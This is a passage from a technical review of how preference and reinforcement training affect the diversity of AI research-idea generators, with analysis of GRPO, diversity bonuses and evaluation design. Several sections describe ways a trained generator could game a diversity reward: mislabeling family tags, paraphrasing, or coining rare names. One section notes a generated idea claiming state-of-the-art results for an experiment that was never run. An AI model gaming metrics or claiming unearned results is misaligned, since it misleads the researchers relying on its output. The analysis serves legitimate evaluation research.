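| 30 billion parameters | 81.5% | 83.0% |
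| 4 billion parameters | 76.5% | 76.0% |
| 30 billion, rewarded by an untrained judge | 73.0% | 70.5% |

The percentages are win rates over the untrained generator, so 50% would mean no improvement. No scientists took part in these comparisons. Models voted on which of two abstracts would have the higher citation count, and the reward model had been trained on the same question in the same words. The vote matched actual citation counts for 84.4% of pairs of real papers, but that does not show how well it works on proposals that nobody has carried out.

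In the last row of the table, an ordinary 4-billion-parameter chat model replaced Scientific Judge, and the larger generator still achieved 73% of the gain over an even split on the earlier papers and 62% on the later ones. Much of the improvement may therefore come from learning what kind of abstract language models rate highly. Citation data added to the improvement but was not its main source.

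### How a narrow generator could win

Each vote compares two ideas for one seed paper, so the votes don't measure whether a generator proposes similar ideas across the 200 seed papers. If the trained generator always suggested an adaptive version of the seed paper's method, and the judges liked adaptive methods, it would win most of the votes.

The win rate doesn't measure the variety of ideas for a single paper either. Suppose the untrained generator chooses evenly among five directions for each seed paper. A win rate of about 82% is compatible with each of the following changes.

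| What training changed | Win rate | Effective number of directions |
|---|---|---|
| Every direction stays equally common, but the proposals are better written | 82% | 5.0 |
| The generator behaves as if it kept the best of five old ideas, and the judges rank ideas only by direction | 82% | 2.3 |
| The generator always proposes one direction, which the judges prefer to each of the others 90% of the time | 82% | 1.0 |

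A high win rate is therefore not evidence of narrowing either. Picking the best of about five ideas from the untrained generator would be enough to achieve it, and if the judges care mainly about presentation, even that selection could leave the mix of research directions unchanged.

Tong and colleagues print three pairs of ideas from before and after training. One seed paper argues that reinforcement learning keeps a model close to what it could already do. The untrained generator proposed making the model's outputs more varied before reinforcement learning begins, and the trained one proposed rewarding the model for exploring unlikely answers, guided by its uncertainty. For a paper on financial reasoning, the proposal changed from a model that asks for missing data to one that adapts to live market data. For a paper on a model that uses Python tools, the proposal changed from a team of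 specialized agents to a single agent that learns new tools as it works.

Three chosen examples cannot show whether the trained generator is starting to repeat a formula. All three trained ideas adjust something "dynamically" while the system runs, but two of the three untrained ideas use the same word, and all three seed papers are about training language models to reason. The voting models' reasons may be more informative. They favored the trained ideas as easy to adopt, broadly reusable and in line with current trends. A generator can give almost any proposal these qualities without drawing closely on the seed paper.

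Tong and colleagues report no measure of diversity in the main text or in the appendices on training and example ideas. They leave "better recognizing distinctive and diverse research ideas" to future work.

### Citation levels for a stated research goal

In *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) object that Tong and colleagues compare papers with different research goals. A judge trained on such comparisons may respond to a topic's popularity or to how an abstract presents its results. Kale and colleagues' reward model therefore scores an idea together with its research goal.

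They sampled about 100,000 computer science papers from 2010 to 2024 and had a language model extract a research goal and a description of the idea from each, leaving out the results. They then divided the papers into five levels by citations per year, with boundaries at about 0.3 and at 5, 15 and 40. They trained the reward model on half of the papers and the generator on the other half.

The reward model predicted the exact level for 48.0% of test papers and came within one level for 90.6%. Always predicting the most common level would be correct for 21%, and GPT-5 was correct for 27.7%. The levels adjust for a paper's age but not its subfield, so a popular topic can raise a paper's level regardless of the idea. A simple statistical model given only the words of the research goal reached 34.5%, and adding the words of the idea raised this to just 36.2%.

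This matters less in training, because GRPO subtracts the average reward of the four ideas the generator writes for each goal, so any part of the reward that depends only on the goal cancels out. Training depends instead on the differences in reward between ideas for the same goal. The 48.0% does not measure how well the reward model judges those differences, because each paper supplied one goal and one idea. The reward model also never learned from two ideas for the same goal, so the objection that Kale and colleagues raise against the paired papers applies to their own data as well.

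The five levels also change how training affects variety. The reward is 0, 1.25, 2.5, 3.75 or 5, depending on the predicted level. If all four ideas reach the same level, every credit is zero, so several directions can coexist once the reward model places them all at the top level. This puts less pressure on variety than a win-rate reward, under which some idea always loses. But when the levels differ, the size of the difference hardly matters. A group with three ideas at the fourth level and one at the fifth gets credits of −0.58 and +1.73, the same as if the three were at the lowest level. The KL weight of 0.01 is ten times Scientific Thinker's but still small for a reward scale of 0 to 5.

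### More detail or better directions

Kale and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the ideas from real papers, then applied reinforcement learning. To evaluate each stage, they generated one idea for each of 7,472 research goals. Given the goal, three language models compared each generated idea with the original paper's idea and judged whether the generated one was impactful by that standard. The table gives the share judged impactful, which the paper calls the impact rate.

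| Judge | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.66% | 27.30% | 50.58% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.60% | 59.53% | 81.80% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.45% | 4.80% | 19.90% |
| Majority vote | 30.66% | 26.61% | 51.66% |

Reinforcement learning improved the ideas according to all three judges, but GPT-4.1 approved four times as many of the final ideas as GPT-5.1 did. The majority figure of 51.66% is therefore better evidence that the ideas improved than that they are good.

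Kale and colleagues read the outputs and found that the base model's ideas tended to be abstract, while the final model's were "implementation-oriented", with named modules and clearer procedures. In their main example, the goal is to detect faked faces from color, infrared and depth images. The base model proposed processing each kind of image separately, combining the results, pretraining on unlabeled data and then fine-tuning. The final model proposed much the same plan under the name MAViT, with named components and two specific pretraining tasks. Its output also included a claim of "state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets", although nobody had run the experiment.

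A reader sorting these ideas by method could easily put both in the same direction. The goal mentions the type of network, the pretraining and the fine-tuning, which leaves the generator few other directions. In this example, the higher rating came from more detail, and training neither added nor removed a direction. If this holds for most of the 7,472 goals, the impact rate could rise by 21 points without much effect on variety. The generator might also have learned to give every goal a named architecture with several modules, which would make its ideas more alike across goals. The paper's main text and results tables contain no measure of diversity that could distinguish these possibilities.

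### One researcher's taste at a time

Citations combine the preferences of thousands of scientists into one signal. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) instead train a separate reward model and generator for each of five "researchers". Two were people who had completed or were still in PhD-level training, whom the paper calls PhD researchers. The other three were the language models GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. For each of 400 real requests for research ideas, five language models proposed one idea each, and the team collected ratings of all 2,000 ideas.

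Each generator starts from Qwen3-8B and trains with GRPO in groups of eight. Before scoring, another model rewrites every idea in neutral language so that persuasive wording doesn't earn a higher score. The reward is the predicted rating minus penalties for faults such as misrepresenting earlier work, poor feasibility, excessive length and lack of novelty. The novelty penalty compares an idea with the literature supplied for the request, not with the generator's other ideas, so it doesn't discourage the generator from using the same recipe for every request. The KL weight and the entropy bonus are both zero.

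The three language models and two PhD researchers then each compared ideas from GPT-4.1 with ideas from the generator trained on their own ratings. The language models preferred their generators in 57% to 68% of 76 comparisons, and the PhD researchers preferred theirs in 19 and 17 of 30. The PhD researchers' choices are the only human judgments of trained generators in the three studies, and they are weak evidence. Together they favored the trained generators in 36 of 60 comparisons, and choosing at random would produce a total at least that high about 8% of the time.

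The ratings show how much tastes overlap. The next table gives the share of idea pairs that each reward model ranked in the same order as the person did.

| Whose preferences | Model trained on own ratings | On the other person's ratings | On Terra's | On Gemini's | On Haiku's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhD researcher 1 | 76.6% | 74.7% | 67.1% | 60.5% | 54.4% |
| PhD researcher 2 | 80.0% | 74.6% | 62.0% | 53.0% | 45.8% |

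Each of the two people's ratings predicted the other's choices fairly well. Reward models trained on language models' ratings were much worse at predicting the people's choices, and one did worse than chance. Part of this gap may arise because only these reward models received a literature review as input. Still, the gap is a reason to doubt that a panel of language models, like those in the two citation studies, votes as scientists would.

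### Whether many tastes spread ideas out

Personal generators could protect variety across a community even if each one is narrow. In the earlier example, 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10% of scientists favor five different directions. A single generator trained on their pooled preferences, with a β of 0.1, had an effective number of directions of 1.6. If every scientist instead has a personal generator that always proposes their favorite direction, the community receives all five in the original proportions, and the effective number is 4.7.

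The benefit shrinks when scientists agree. If 70% share a favorite and the rest divide evenly among the other four directions, the community's figure is 2.8. That is still better than the pooled generator, which would give the favorite nearly every time.

Some of Gu and colleagues' results support this argument. They had the three language models compare neutral rewrites of the generators' ideas for 30 requests. In all six pairings, the judge preferred the generator trained on its own ratings, and the other generator won only 3% to 37% of comparisons. The generators had therefore become different in ways the judges could recognize. The reward models for Gemini and Haiku were almost interchangeable at predicting each other's ratings, yet each judge preferred its own generator in 19 of 30 cases. Training may have magnified a small difference in the judges' preferences, but with so few comparisons,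 the result could be due to chance.

But the generators could differ without proposing different research directions, since a judge might score its own generator's ideas higher for their level of detail or type of experiment. All five generators also start from the same model and use the same prompt, neutral rewriter and penalties for poor quality. In tests with Terra as the judge, the full system beat a version without the quality judge in 91% of comparisons and a version without the personal reward model in 67%. The shared part of the reward thus seems to have mattered more than the personal part.

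The ratings are also limited because each researcher chose among ideas that language models had already written, so the reward models learned how tastes differ only within that range. A scientist who would have preferred a direction that none of the five models proposed could not express that preference. Personalizing the reward cannot restore directions missing from both the ratings and the generator.

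The outlook is worse for an individual user, because each scientist in the example above receives only the one direction they already like. That may suit someone who wants a generator to save them time, but it is much less useful to someone hoping for an idea they would not have considered. A research group with similar tastes could also reinforce its own habits. In Xu and colleagues' test with 95 researchers, penalizing overlap between people reduced repetition more than detailed personal profiles alone did. This suggests a partial remedy, but the penalty only makes ideas differ more between users and does not widen the set that any one user sees.

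### The pull of popular topics

Critics of citation-based rewards can point to Scientific Judge's explanations, some of which favor papers for their popular topics or well-known brands. In one example, it preferred a report on a language model to a paper on formal verification because the report addressed "a trending and highly competitive area". In another, it gave the "brand power" of Google's Gemini models as a reason. Both predictions were correct. The papers in each pair were matched by subfield and date, which removes differences between fields but doesn't control for how fashionable a topic is within its field. These explanations came from the 30-billion-parameter judge. A smaller judge, trained on the same pairs, supplied the generator's reward.

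Tong and colleagues also tested their judges on 245 pairs with closely related subject matter, as measured by embeddings, and on 541 pairs linked to the same faculty member. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 points, so the judges learned something besides broad topic and reputation. The tournament also reduces the effect of a topic's popularity, because all eight ideas in a group respond to the same seed paper, much as ideas in Kale and colleagues' system share a research goal. A fashionable topic can gain an advantage only when some of the eight ideas move toward it and others don't. The prompt permits such moves, so a generator could learn to turn unrelated seed papers into ideas about language models or reinforcement learning.

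Varied seed papers are the best reason to expect the ideas to stay varied. A generator that reads 200 papers on 200 subjects is unlikely to give the same proposal for each. But this variety comes from the seed papers, and it can hide a loss of variety in what the generator adds. It is also narrower than it looks if every seed paper is already highly cited, as in Scientific Thinker's training.

An invented example shows how the loss could go unnoticed. Suppose a generator receives 200 seed papers on different subjects and uses four methods equally often. Most of the distance between two of its ideas comes from their subjects, so the distance is 0.60 if they use different methods and 0.54 if they use the same one. The mean distance is about 0.585. If training leaves only one method, the mean falls by 8%, to 0.54, while the effective number of methods falls from 4 to 1. Each idea might still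 be a sensible response to its seed paper, so a scientist who saw only that idea would not notice the loss.

### What can be inferred without a count of directions

In each study, language models preferred the trained generator on prompts outside its training set, so preference training taught the generators something general. None of the three rewards favors an idea for differing from the generator's other ideas, and the KL penalties are small or absent. If the reward model favored a narrow recipe, nothing in the training would stop the generator from using it widely. Narrowing is therefore a reasonable concern with these designs, but it has not been shown as a result.

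These generators are most likely to lose variety in the methods and styles of their proposals across many prompts, since the seed papers, goals or requests determine the subjects. The example ideas suggest that each reward produces its own style. Scientific Thinker's examples are adaptive frameworks, Kale and colleagues' main example is an architecture with named modules, and TIGER's is a controlled comparison of two ways to build training environments. The prompts explain some of this difference, because TIGER's includes an explicit instruction to propose a comparison that can rule out other explanations. If the styles do differ, using several of these generators would recover some variety that any one of them lacks.

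The loss might also be small, because all three systems start from models that have already gone through general post-training. Kale and colleagues' supervised stage could even have widened the generator's range, because it used ideas from about 35,000 papers.

No one has measured how many directions these generators offer for one prompt, how many methods they use across prompts, or whether either number changed during training. The experiments already produced much of the material needed to do so. Scientific Thinker's training produced about 32,000 ideas in groups of eight, each group sharing a seed paper, and Kale and colleagues' evaluation produced ideas from three successive checkpoints for each of 7,472 goals. If the developers kept these ideas, sorting a sample by method would give a first answer without another training run.

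## Rewards designed to keep a generator's ideas apart

If a generator loses variety under one reward and keeps it under another, with the same starting model, data and amount of training, then the reward caused at least part of the loss. Changing the reward can therefore help test what caused the loss. But a large enough bonus for variety might broaden any generator's ideas, whatever had narrowed them, so an experiment is more informative if it removes one suspected cause and leaves the rest of the reward unchanged.

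### A correction for favored methods

*REI* comes closest to such an experiment. It trains an idea generator on the histories of code repositories, where each record contains the state of the code, a change someone made and its measured effect. The generator first learns by imitating successful changes. A second model, the verifier, learns from successes and failures to predict how useful a change will be, and GRPO then trains the generator on the verifier's scores. The reward predicts results instead of scientists' approval, but like a research preference model, it scores an idea without running it.

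The main public test uses the nanoGPT speedrun, an open competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. The generator has half a billion parameters and trains on 79 past entries. For each of 28 new situations, it proposes eight one-line changes, which fall into five method families: low-level system code, the optimizer, the architecture, attention and the loss function. The most common family's share of the proposals rose from 41.5% before GRPO to 60.8% afterward, on average over five runs.

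A more accurate verifier made the narrowing worse. *REI* added different amounts of random noise to the verifier's scores, so that it ranked pairs of past changes correctly 55%, 67% or 83% of the time. At those accuracies, the top family's final share was 49.1%, 58.8% and 62.5%. Errors in the reward therefore don't explain the loss of variety. This fits the earlier calculation for GRPO, in which a given gap between directions matters more when the scores vary less for other reasons.

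The correction, called SPOD, tries to remove the advantage that an idea gets merely from belonging to a favored family. It has four steps:

1. Label each idea with its method family. If no list of families exists, a language model assigns the labels.
2. Estimate each family's average reward, μ_c, from a fixed reference set of labeled ideas. Then compute φ(c) = (μ_c − μ̄)/σ, where μ̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the family averages.
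3. Subtract γ · s · φ(c) from the idea's reward, where s is the standard deviation of rewards in its GRPO group. The constant γ sets the strength of the correction and equals 1 in the main experiments.
4. Exempt the highest-scoring idea of each family in the group, so that only the family's other ideas lose reward.

In the medical example, six retrieval ideas score 0.8 and the other four ideas score 0.5, which makes s about 0.147. If the families have the same averages in the reference set, φ is 1.73 for retrieval and −0.58 for the other three families. One retrieval idea is exempt and keeps its reward of 0.8, while the other five drop to 0.55. Under plain GRPO, the credits of the six retrieval ideas total +4.9. With the correction, the exempt idea gets +2.9 and the other five get −0.2 each, for a total of +1.9. Training still favors retrieval, but much less, and it no longer rewards the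 other five ideas.

The example also shows an oddity in the formula. When a family's rewards are below average, φ is negative and the "correction" becomes a bonus, but the family's best idea, which is exempt, doesn't receive it. The single checking idea gets no bonus because it is the only one in its family and therefore the best. The weaker of the two voting ideas does get the bonus and can end up ahead of the better one.

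*REI* proves that, with the group's standard deviation treated as fixed, the first three steps leave competition within a family unchanged and multiply the part of the credit that comes from family averages by 1 − γs/σ. This factor is negative if γ is 1 and rewards vary more across the group than family averages do. The correction then penalizes a family for having high rewards instead of merely removing its advantage. In the medical example the factor is −0.13, and retrieval stays ahead only because of the exemption.

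### Variety with and without the correction

The table gives the speedrun results. A family counts as correct if it contains a change that people made successfully from the same state of the code. The two GRPO columns are averages over five runs.

| | Before GRPO | Plain GRPO | GRPO with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct families among eight ideas | 3.68 | 3.05 | 3.76 |
| Share of the most common family | 41.5% | 60.8% | 35.5% |
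| Top-ranked idea is in a correct family | 39.1% | 29.6% | 40.0% |
| At least one of eight is in a correct family | 78.3% | 72.2% | 87.0% |

The correction restored the lost variety without a visible drop in quality. The evidence on the top-ranked idea is much weaker than the evidence on variety. It comes from 23 situations, and plain GRPO did better on that measure in two of the five runs.

GRPO reduced diversity by different amounts on the other two datasets. On a company's recommender system, which chooses what to show to users, it lowered the average number of distinct families from 3.05 to 2.54, and the correction raised it to 3.32. On proposals for speeding up the Rust compiler, which had six families, GRPO lowered the average only from 4.62 to 4.42, and the correction raised it to 4.54. The Rust generator learned from 1,414 situations instead of 79, which may have limited the loss,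 but the model and the task were also different.

The recommender system provides the best evidence on quality because a coding agent implemented the ideas and training runs tested whether they worked. With the correction, the top-ranked idea improved the system's training loss for 69% of prompts, up from 68% without it, and at least one of the top three ideas did so for 83%, up from 79%. These gains are small, and *REI* gives no margin of error for them, but they suggest that the additional variety was of some use.

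The correction's advantage is clearer in a simulation of 30 successive rounds on the speedrun, where the total reward was 246.5 compared with 197.2. However, much of this advantage is built into the simulation, because it gives each family a finite list of past improvements and draws on them according to how often the generator proposes that family. A generator that keeps returning to one family must eventually run out of improvements, and plain GRPO spent about nine of the 30 rounds on exhausted families.

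### What the controls show about the cause

Several controls suggest that reward differences between families caused the narrowing. In one run, adding labels without changing the reward left the top family's share at 64.3%. Adding the correction reduced it to 38.8%, and adding the exemption reduced it further to 33.5%. When *REI* randomly shuffled the values of φ among the families, the share averaged 64.9%.

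The most convincing control replaces some of the labels with wrong ones. The top family's share was 35.7% with 30% of labels wrong, 46.0% with half wrong and 60.7% with 80% wrong. At 80%, the labels carry no information, because a label picked at random from five would be wrong that often. When every label was wrong, the share rose to 86.2%, far worse than under plain GRPO. The correction then tends to favor the family it should hold back. The 86.2% result contradicts *REI*'s conclusion that bad labels never make the method worse than plain GRPO.

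Variety thus changed with the favored family's reward advantage, while the starting model and training data stayed the same. This is strong evidence that the reward caused the loss of variety during GRPO. It doesn't explain why one family already made up 41.5% of the proposals before GRPO began.

### How a generator could satisfy the correction without better ideas

The speedrun test is closer to research than the other experiments in this section because its ideas are proposals for improving the training of language models. But each proposal is a single line, and a family such as "optimizer" contains many directions in the sense used here. A generator that repeated the same five ideas, one per family, would look diverse and would always have at least one idea in a correct family.

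A correct family does not guarantee a good idea either. In one test, the successful change was to add weight decay, a standard way to keep a model's parameters small. The corrected generator received credit for "Single step SGD, increased step size and mini-batch size, decreased warmup steps", which also concerns the optimizer but has little else in common with weight decay.

Each idea also starts with a tag that names its family, so a generator could avoid the penalty by writing an attention idea under another tag. The printed examples include such mismatches even from generators trained without the correction. One idea tagged as architecture reads "Merged batched attention with gradient attention".

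*REI* checked its results with two simpler labelers, one based on keywords and the other on similarity in word use. The correction still increased the number of distinct families compared with plain GRPO, but by 0.25 and 0.46 instead of 0.79. Cruder labelers would miss part of a real gain, so the smaller increase does not prove mislabeling. Human readers who didn't see the tags could settle how much of the gain is real.

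### How GRPO cancels a diversity bonus

A more obvious remedy is to reward each idea for differing from the others in its group. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that GRPO can cancel this bonus.

The problem is easiest to see with two ideas. Let their qualities be q₁ and q₂ and the distance between them d, and let each idea's reward be its quality multiplied by 1 + λd, where λ sets the size of the bonus. Both ideas get the same multiplier because the distance is mutual. GRPO subtracts the average of the two rewards, so the first idea's credit is

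½ (q₁ − q₂)(1 + λd),

and the second idea's credit is the negative of this. If the ideas are equally good, both get zero, whether they are completely different or identical. If their quality differs, the bonus increases the credit of the better one and the penalty of the other. A larger λ therefore pushes the generator toward a single answer most strongly when it has just produced two different ones.

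In larger groups, GRPO keeps part of the diversity bonus. Subtracting the group's average reward is normally harmless because the other ideas' rewards do not depend on the idea being scored. With a diversity bonus, however, an unusual idea also raises the rewards of the ideas it differs from, which raises the average that GRPO subtracts from the unusual idea's reward.

In a group of K ideas, each pair's bonus adds to the group's total reward twice, once for each member. GRPO counts an idea's own bonus in full but subtracts 1/(K − 1) of what the idea adds to the others' rewards. The bonus therefore gets a weight of (K − 2)/(K − 1) instead of the 2 that would reflect its full effect. GRPO always keeps less than half of the intended bonus: none with two ideas, a third with four, and three-sevenths with eight.

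This can't explain why Si and colleagues' similarity penalty gave no clear gain, because that penalty compared ideas with those from the previous epoch rather than with one another.

Gao and colleagues propose Team-GRPO, which credits each idea with K times the difference between the group's average reward with that idea and the average recomputed without it. When a group has only two ideas, removing one leaves nothing to compare, so the method uses an estimate based on the remaining idea and the rest of the batch. A bonus based on pairwise distances requires no extra calls to the reward model.

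A developer can sometimes get the same result by increasing the bonus weight λ. If the bonus is added to the quality score, GRPO needs three times the intended weight with groups of four and 7/3 times with groups of eight, but no weight works with groups of two. If the bonus multiplies quality, as above, no weight is exactly right for any group size. In exact calculations, the best weight recovered 11% of the optimal reward with two ideas, 89% with four and 96% with eight, so the cancellation is a much more serious problem in very small groups.

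Team-GRPO does not suit every reward. In the tournament that trained Scientific Thinker, an idea's reward is the share of the other ideas in its group that it beats, so the group's average reward is always one half. Team-GRPO credits ideas for raising that average, so it would give the generator no learning signal on average. To use it, a developer would first have to replace the win rates with a score that can rise for the whole group.

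### Distinct answers with groups of two and eight

Gao and colleagues tested the methods on NoveltyBench, which measures how many of ten answers to each open-ended prompt are meaningfully different. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, a chat model, on 4,000 prompts from real users and tested it on 400 others, with three runs for each setting.

| Training | Distinct answers out of 10 | Quality of the first answer |
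|---|---|---|
| None | 4.33 | 7.58 |
| GRPO, groups of two | 2.65 | 9.04 |
| Team-GRPO, groups of two | 4.56 | 8.51 |
| GRPO, groups of eight | 3.51 | 9.07 |
| Team-GRPO, groups of eight | 4.55 | 8.70 |

With groups of two, GRPO reduced the number of distinct answers by more than a third, even though its reward included a diversity bonus. Team-GRPO mostly preserved variety rather than increasing it, since its diversity figure of 4.56 was only slightly above the original model's. Asked for a random prime number between 1 and 50, the GRPO model answered 23 in seven of ten attempts, while the Team-GRPO model named six different primes. Team-GRPO's first answers scored 0.53 lower than GRPO's but 0.93 higher than the original model's.

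GRPO had also moved the model farther from its starting point, which could by itself explain some of the loss. But when Gao and colleagues compared checkpoints at the same KL divergence from the original model, Team-GRPO still gave 1.12 more distinct answers than GRPO. Changing λ tests the explanation more directly. As the theory predicts, the average distance between answers in GRPO's groups of two fell from 0.193 to 0.147 as λ rose from 0.25 to 2, while under Team-GRPO it rose from 0.231 to 0.293 as λ went from 1 to 4.

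A second experiment trained the model to answer survey questions in the same proportions as people in a given country. With groups of two, GRPO made the model give the majority answer nearly every time, and its squared error rose from 0.20 to 0.49. Team-GRPO lowered the error to 0.08. An algorithm can therefore exaggerate a majority even when the reward favors giving minority answers in their correct proportion. This effect is in addition to the amplification that occurs at the KL-penalized optimum.

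Neither experiment used research ideas, for which the diversity bonus would be easy to exploit. The bonus measures distance between embeddings, so a generator could increase it by rewording one method or attaching an unrelated application. Multiplying by quality discourages nonsense but not a well-written paraphrase. The gains on NoveltyBench do go beyond embedding distance, because a separate classifier counted the distinct answers and judgments by another developer's language model confirmed the advantage on 100 prompts. That check would be harder to apply to research proposals, since deciding whether two proposals share a method is harder than deciding whether two prime numbers are the same.

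### Training pairs chosen for rarity

Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO) keeps DPO's training loss and changes only how preference pairs are chosen. From a pool of outputs, Lanchantin and colleagues pair the rarest high-scoring output with the most common low-scoring one, rather than the best with the worst.

A threshold ρ, given as a percentage of the range of scores, sets how close a score must be to the top or bottom of the range to count as "high" or "low". If the scores in a pool run from 0.2 to 1.0 and ρ is 30%, every idea above 0.76 is eligible as the chosen example and every idea below 0.44 as the rejected one. An unusual idea with a score of 0.8 can therefore be used as the chosen example instead of a common one with a score of 1.0. When ρ is zero, the method is the same as ordinary DPO.

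Lanchantin and colleagues tried identifying rare outputs by their low probability under the model, their infrequent words, or the judgment of another language model. For the task of inventing a person's name, city and occupation, they retrained the model during sampling and used word frequency to measure rarity. On average across the three attributes, 54.1% of values in valid answers were distinct, compared with 24.1% for the original model and 8.5% after ordinary DPO. Average quality scores were nearly identical.

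These percentages understate the gain over the original model, because only 46% of that model's 10,000 answers were valid, and a smaller sample contains a smaller share of repeats. The original model gave about 1,100 distinct values per attribute, ordinary DPO about 850 and DivPO about 5,400.

The gains were less impressive on stories. When the models listed five keywords for a story title, DivPO with a ρ of 30% used 74.6% more distinct words than DPO and scored 6.4% lower for quality. Lanchantin and colleagues then had the original model turn the keywords into one-paragraph stories. With a ρ of 20%, the stories had 11% more distinct words than those based on DPO's keywords and scored 2% lower for quality. They had only 2% more distinct words than stories based on the original model's own keywords, at about the same quality.

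Most of these measures reward unusual words, which makes them easy to exploit. For the title "The Eyes of the World", DivPO's keywords included "perspicacious" and "fathomless". A research generator trained this way could learn to give a common method a rare name. Having a language model judge rarity when choosing pairs might avoid this, but in the keyword task that version produced only 2% more distinct words than the original model. A word count may miss the kind of variety such a judge would select, though. Lanchantin and colleagues did not test DivPO on research ideas. The natural version for that task would choose the proposal with the least common direction among those that score well.

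### Separate weights for variety and the reference model

Slocum and colleagues change the objective itself. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, splits the KL penalty into its two parts and maximizes

average reward + α · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref),

where H(π) is the generator's entropy and H(π, π_ref) is the average of −log π_ref over its outputs. Setting α equal to β gives the usual objective. The optimum is proportional to

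π_ref(y)^(β/α) · exp(r(y)/α).

The effect of a reward gap now depends on its size relative to α, so a developer can reduce the amplification of majorities without tying the generator more closely to the reference model. In the earlier example, where 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10% of scientists favor five directions, the usual objective with a β of 0.1 left an effective number of 1.6. Doubling α alone to 0.2 raises it to 2.6, and an α of 1 restores the original shares and an effective number of 4.7. Raising α also reduces imbalances inherited from the reference model. If that model proposes one direction nine times as often as another, setting α to twice β reduces the ratio to three.

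The method can train directly on preference pairs, with the loss

−log σ( α log [π(chosen)/π(rejected)] − β log [π_ref(chosen)/π_ref(rejected)] ).

Its optimum is the same as sampling whole texts from the optimal DPO model at a temperature of α/β. The ordinary temperature setting changes the odds one token at a time, which can make a sentence incoherent. Whole-text temperature preserves the ranking of outputs by probability, so the favored idea remains the most common and the others become less rare.

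Slocum and colleagues compared the method with DPO at various ordinary temperatures, using three measures of quality and three of diversity. For chat responses, it gave a better trade-off on all nine pairings of a quality measure with a diversity measure, although quality still fell when α was large. They also had models attempt mathematics problems up to 128 times. On the hardest school problems, their method solved 10% more than DPO at the standard temperature, and matched DPO's 128-attempt result in 84 attempts. On easy and medium problems, standard DPO did best. The method therefore helps when the first approach often fails and there is time to try many others.

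These experiments do not include research ideas. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to train a model with a separate "diverse mode", tests it on two tasks closer to research. In one, the model proposes hypotheses. In the other, it reads earlier works and writes the title and abstract of a plausible next paper. The paper measures variety with embeddings, a version of the Vendi score and a test of whether outputs imply one another, so it too could count some rewording as variety.

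This problem is even worse for entropy, because the entropy of a text is the entropy of its direction plus the average entropy of the wording within each direction. With four directions, the first part can't exceed log 4, or 1.39. A 300-token proposal with an entropy of 0.5 per token has a total of 150, nearly all of it from wording. A generator in training can therefore gain much more entropy by varying its wording than by proposing a new method.

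The speedrun experiment shows that this can happen. When *REI* added an entropy bonus to GRPO, the generator proposed an average of 3.03 distinct families, compared with 3.05 under plain GRPO. Slocum and colleagues note that entropy bonuses in reinforcement learning are usually orders of magnitude smaller than the one in Soft Preference Learning, so this result doesn't refute their method. But it means the method needs a test in which readers sort the proposals by direction.

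## How to test whether preference training has narrowed a generator

Reward and quality scores, the usual records of a training run, cannot show whether a generator has become narrower, because each score applies to one idea. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai et al., 2026) demonstrates this on problems with many correct answers, such as coloring the points of a graph so that no two connected points have the same color. A program can check whether a coloring is correct and whether it repeats an earlier one. GPT-5.6 Sol tried 128 of these coloring problems eight times each. All 1,024 answers were correct, but the eight answers to a problem contained only 1.16 different colorings on average.

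d'Aliberti and colleagues also followed smaller models through reinforcement learning that rewarded only correctness. The correct answers of Qwen2.5-3B became less varied in 14 of 15 comparisons, which covered three algorithms and five kinds of problem. On short Python programs, the number of problems it solved in more than one way fell from 73 of 128 to as few as 22.

Pandey (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild*, reports a similar failure in a recommendation system. Its accuracy measures looked good while it showed users increasingly repetitive content, and its operators confirmed the problem only when they measured variety directly, one to two weeks later. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, argues that the same problem can occur in a training run while reward rises and KL divergence stays stable. These two papers are weaker evidence because Pandey does not name the system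 and also labeled data for Bajaj's reliability check.

### Prompts, settings and checkpoints

The first step is to choose the prompts and sampling settings before training and keep them the same for every version of the generator. The prompts should be topics or seed papers that do not appear in the training data. With 40 prompts and 32 separately sampled ideas for each, every version produces 1,280 ideas. A temperature of 1 without top-p is the best main setting because it samples directly from the probabilities that training changed. A second set of ideas, sampled at the temperature users will choose, shows what they will see.

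Small changes in wording may matter less than these settings. When *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) changed "a" to "any" in prompts such as "Name a computer scientist", the average number of distinct valid names fell only from 33.2 to 32.7. Research prompts are longer and leave more room for wording to affect the results, so keeping the wording fixed is still safer.

The developer should save checkpoints of the generator immediately before preference training, at several points during it and at the end. Starting the comparison from an earlier model, such as the base model, would include diversity lost in other training stages. The intermediate checkpoints show whether diversity kept falling after quality had stopped improving. If it did, a shorter run would have preserved some diversity without lowering quality.

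### From raw text to labeled directions

Training can change the length and style of ideas without changing the research directions they propose. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) explains why length alone distorts the usual measures of diversity. Longer texts reuse more words, which lowers word-based diversity scores, and an embedding compresses each text into a fixed-size vector, which can blur differences in meaning between longer texts.

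The next step is to have one language model rewrite every idea in the same short form, with a sentence for the question and one or two for the method. The model should leave out invented names and claims of importance. It should receive ideas from all checkpoints, and from people if the test includes them, in random order with no sign of their source. Someone then needs to compare a sample of the rewrites with the originals, because the model can drop the one detail that made an idea different.

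A language model can then sort the ideas for each prompt into directions, taking all checkpoints together so that the same rule applies to each. Two people who don't know which checkpoint produced which idea should judge whether sampled pairs share a direction, including some pairs that the model grouped together and some that it separated. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, two annotators agreed on 98 of 100 outputs, and the model's labels matched all of their final labels. Those outputs came from tasks about professions and proofs, and research ideas will probably be harder to sort. In the mathematics study by Lee and colleagues, the annotators agreed on only 64 of 80 pairs, but the model disagreed with them on just 2 of those 64, so most of its errors were on pairs that people also found difficult.

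Evaluators should also report agreement separately for each checkpoint. If the model counts similar ideas from the untrained generator as different but labels the trained generator's ideas correctly, the test will show a loss of diversity that did not happen.

### Variety within and across prompts

For each prompt, the basic quantity is the share of pairs of ideas that have the same direction. If n ideas fall into directions with counts n₁, n₂ and so on, this share is

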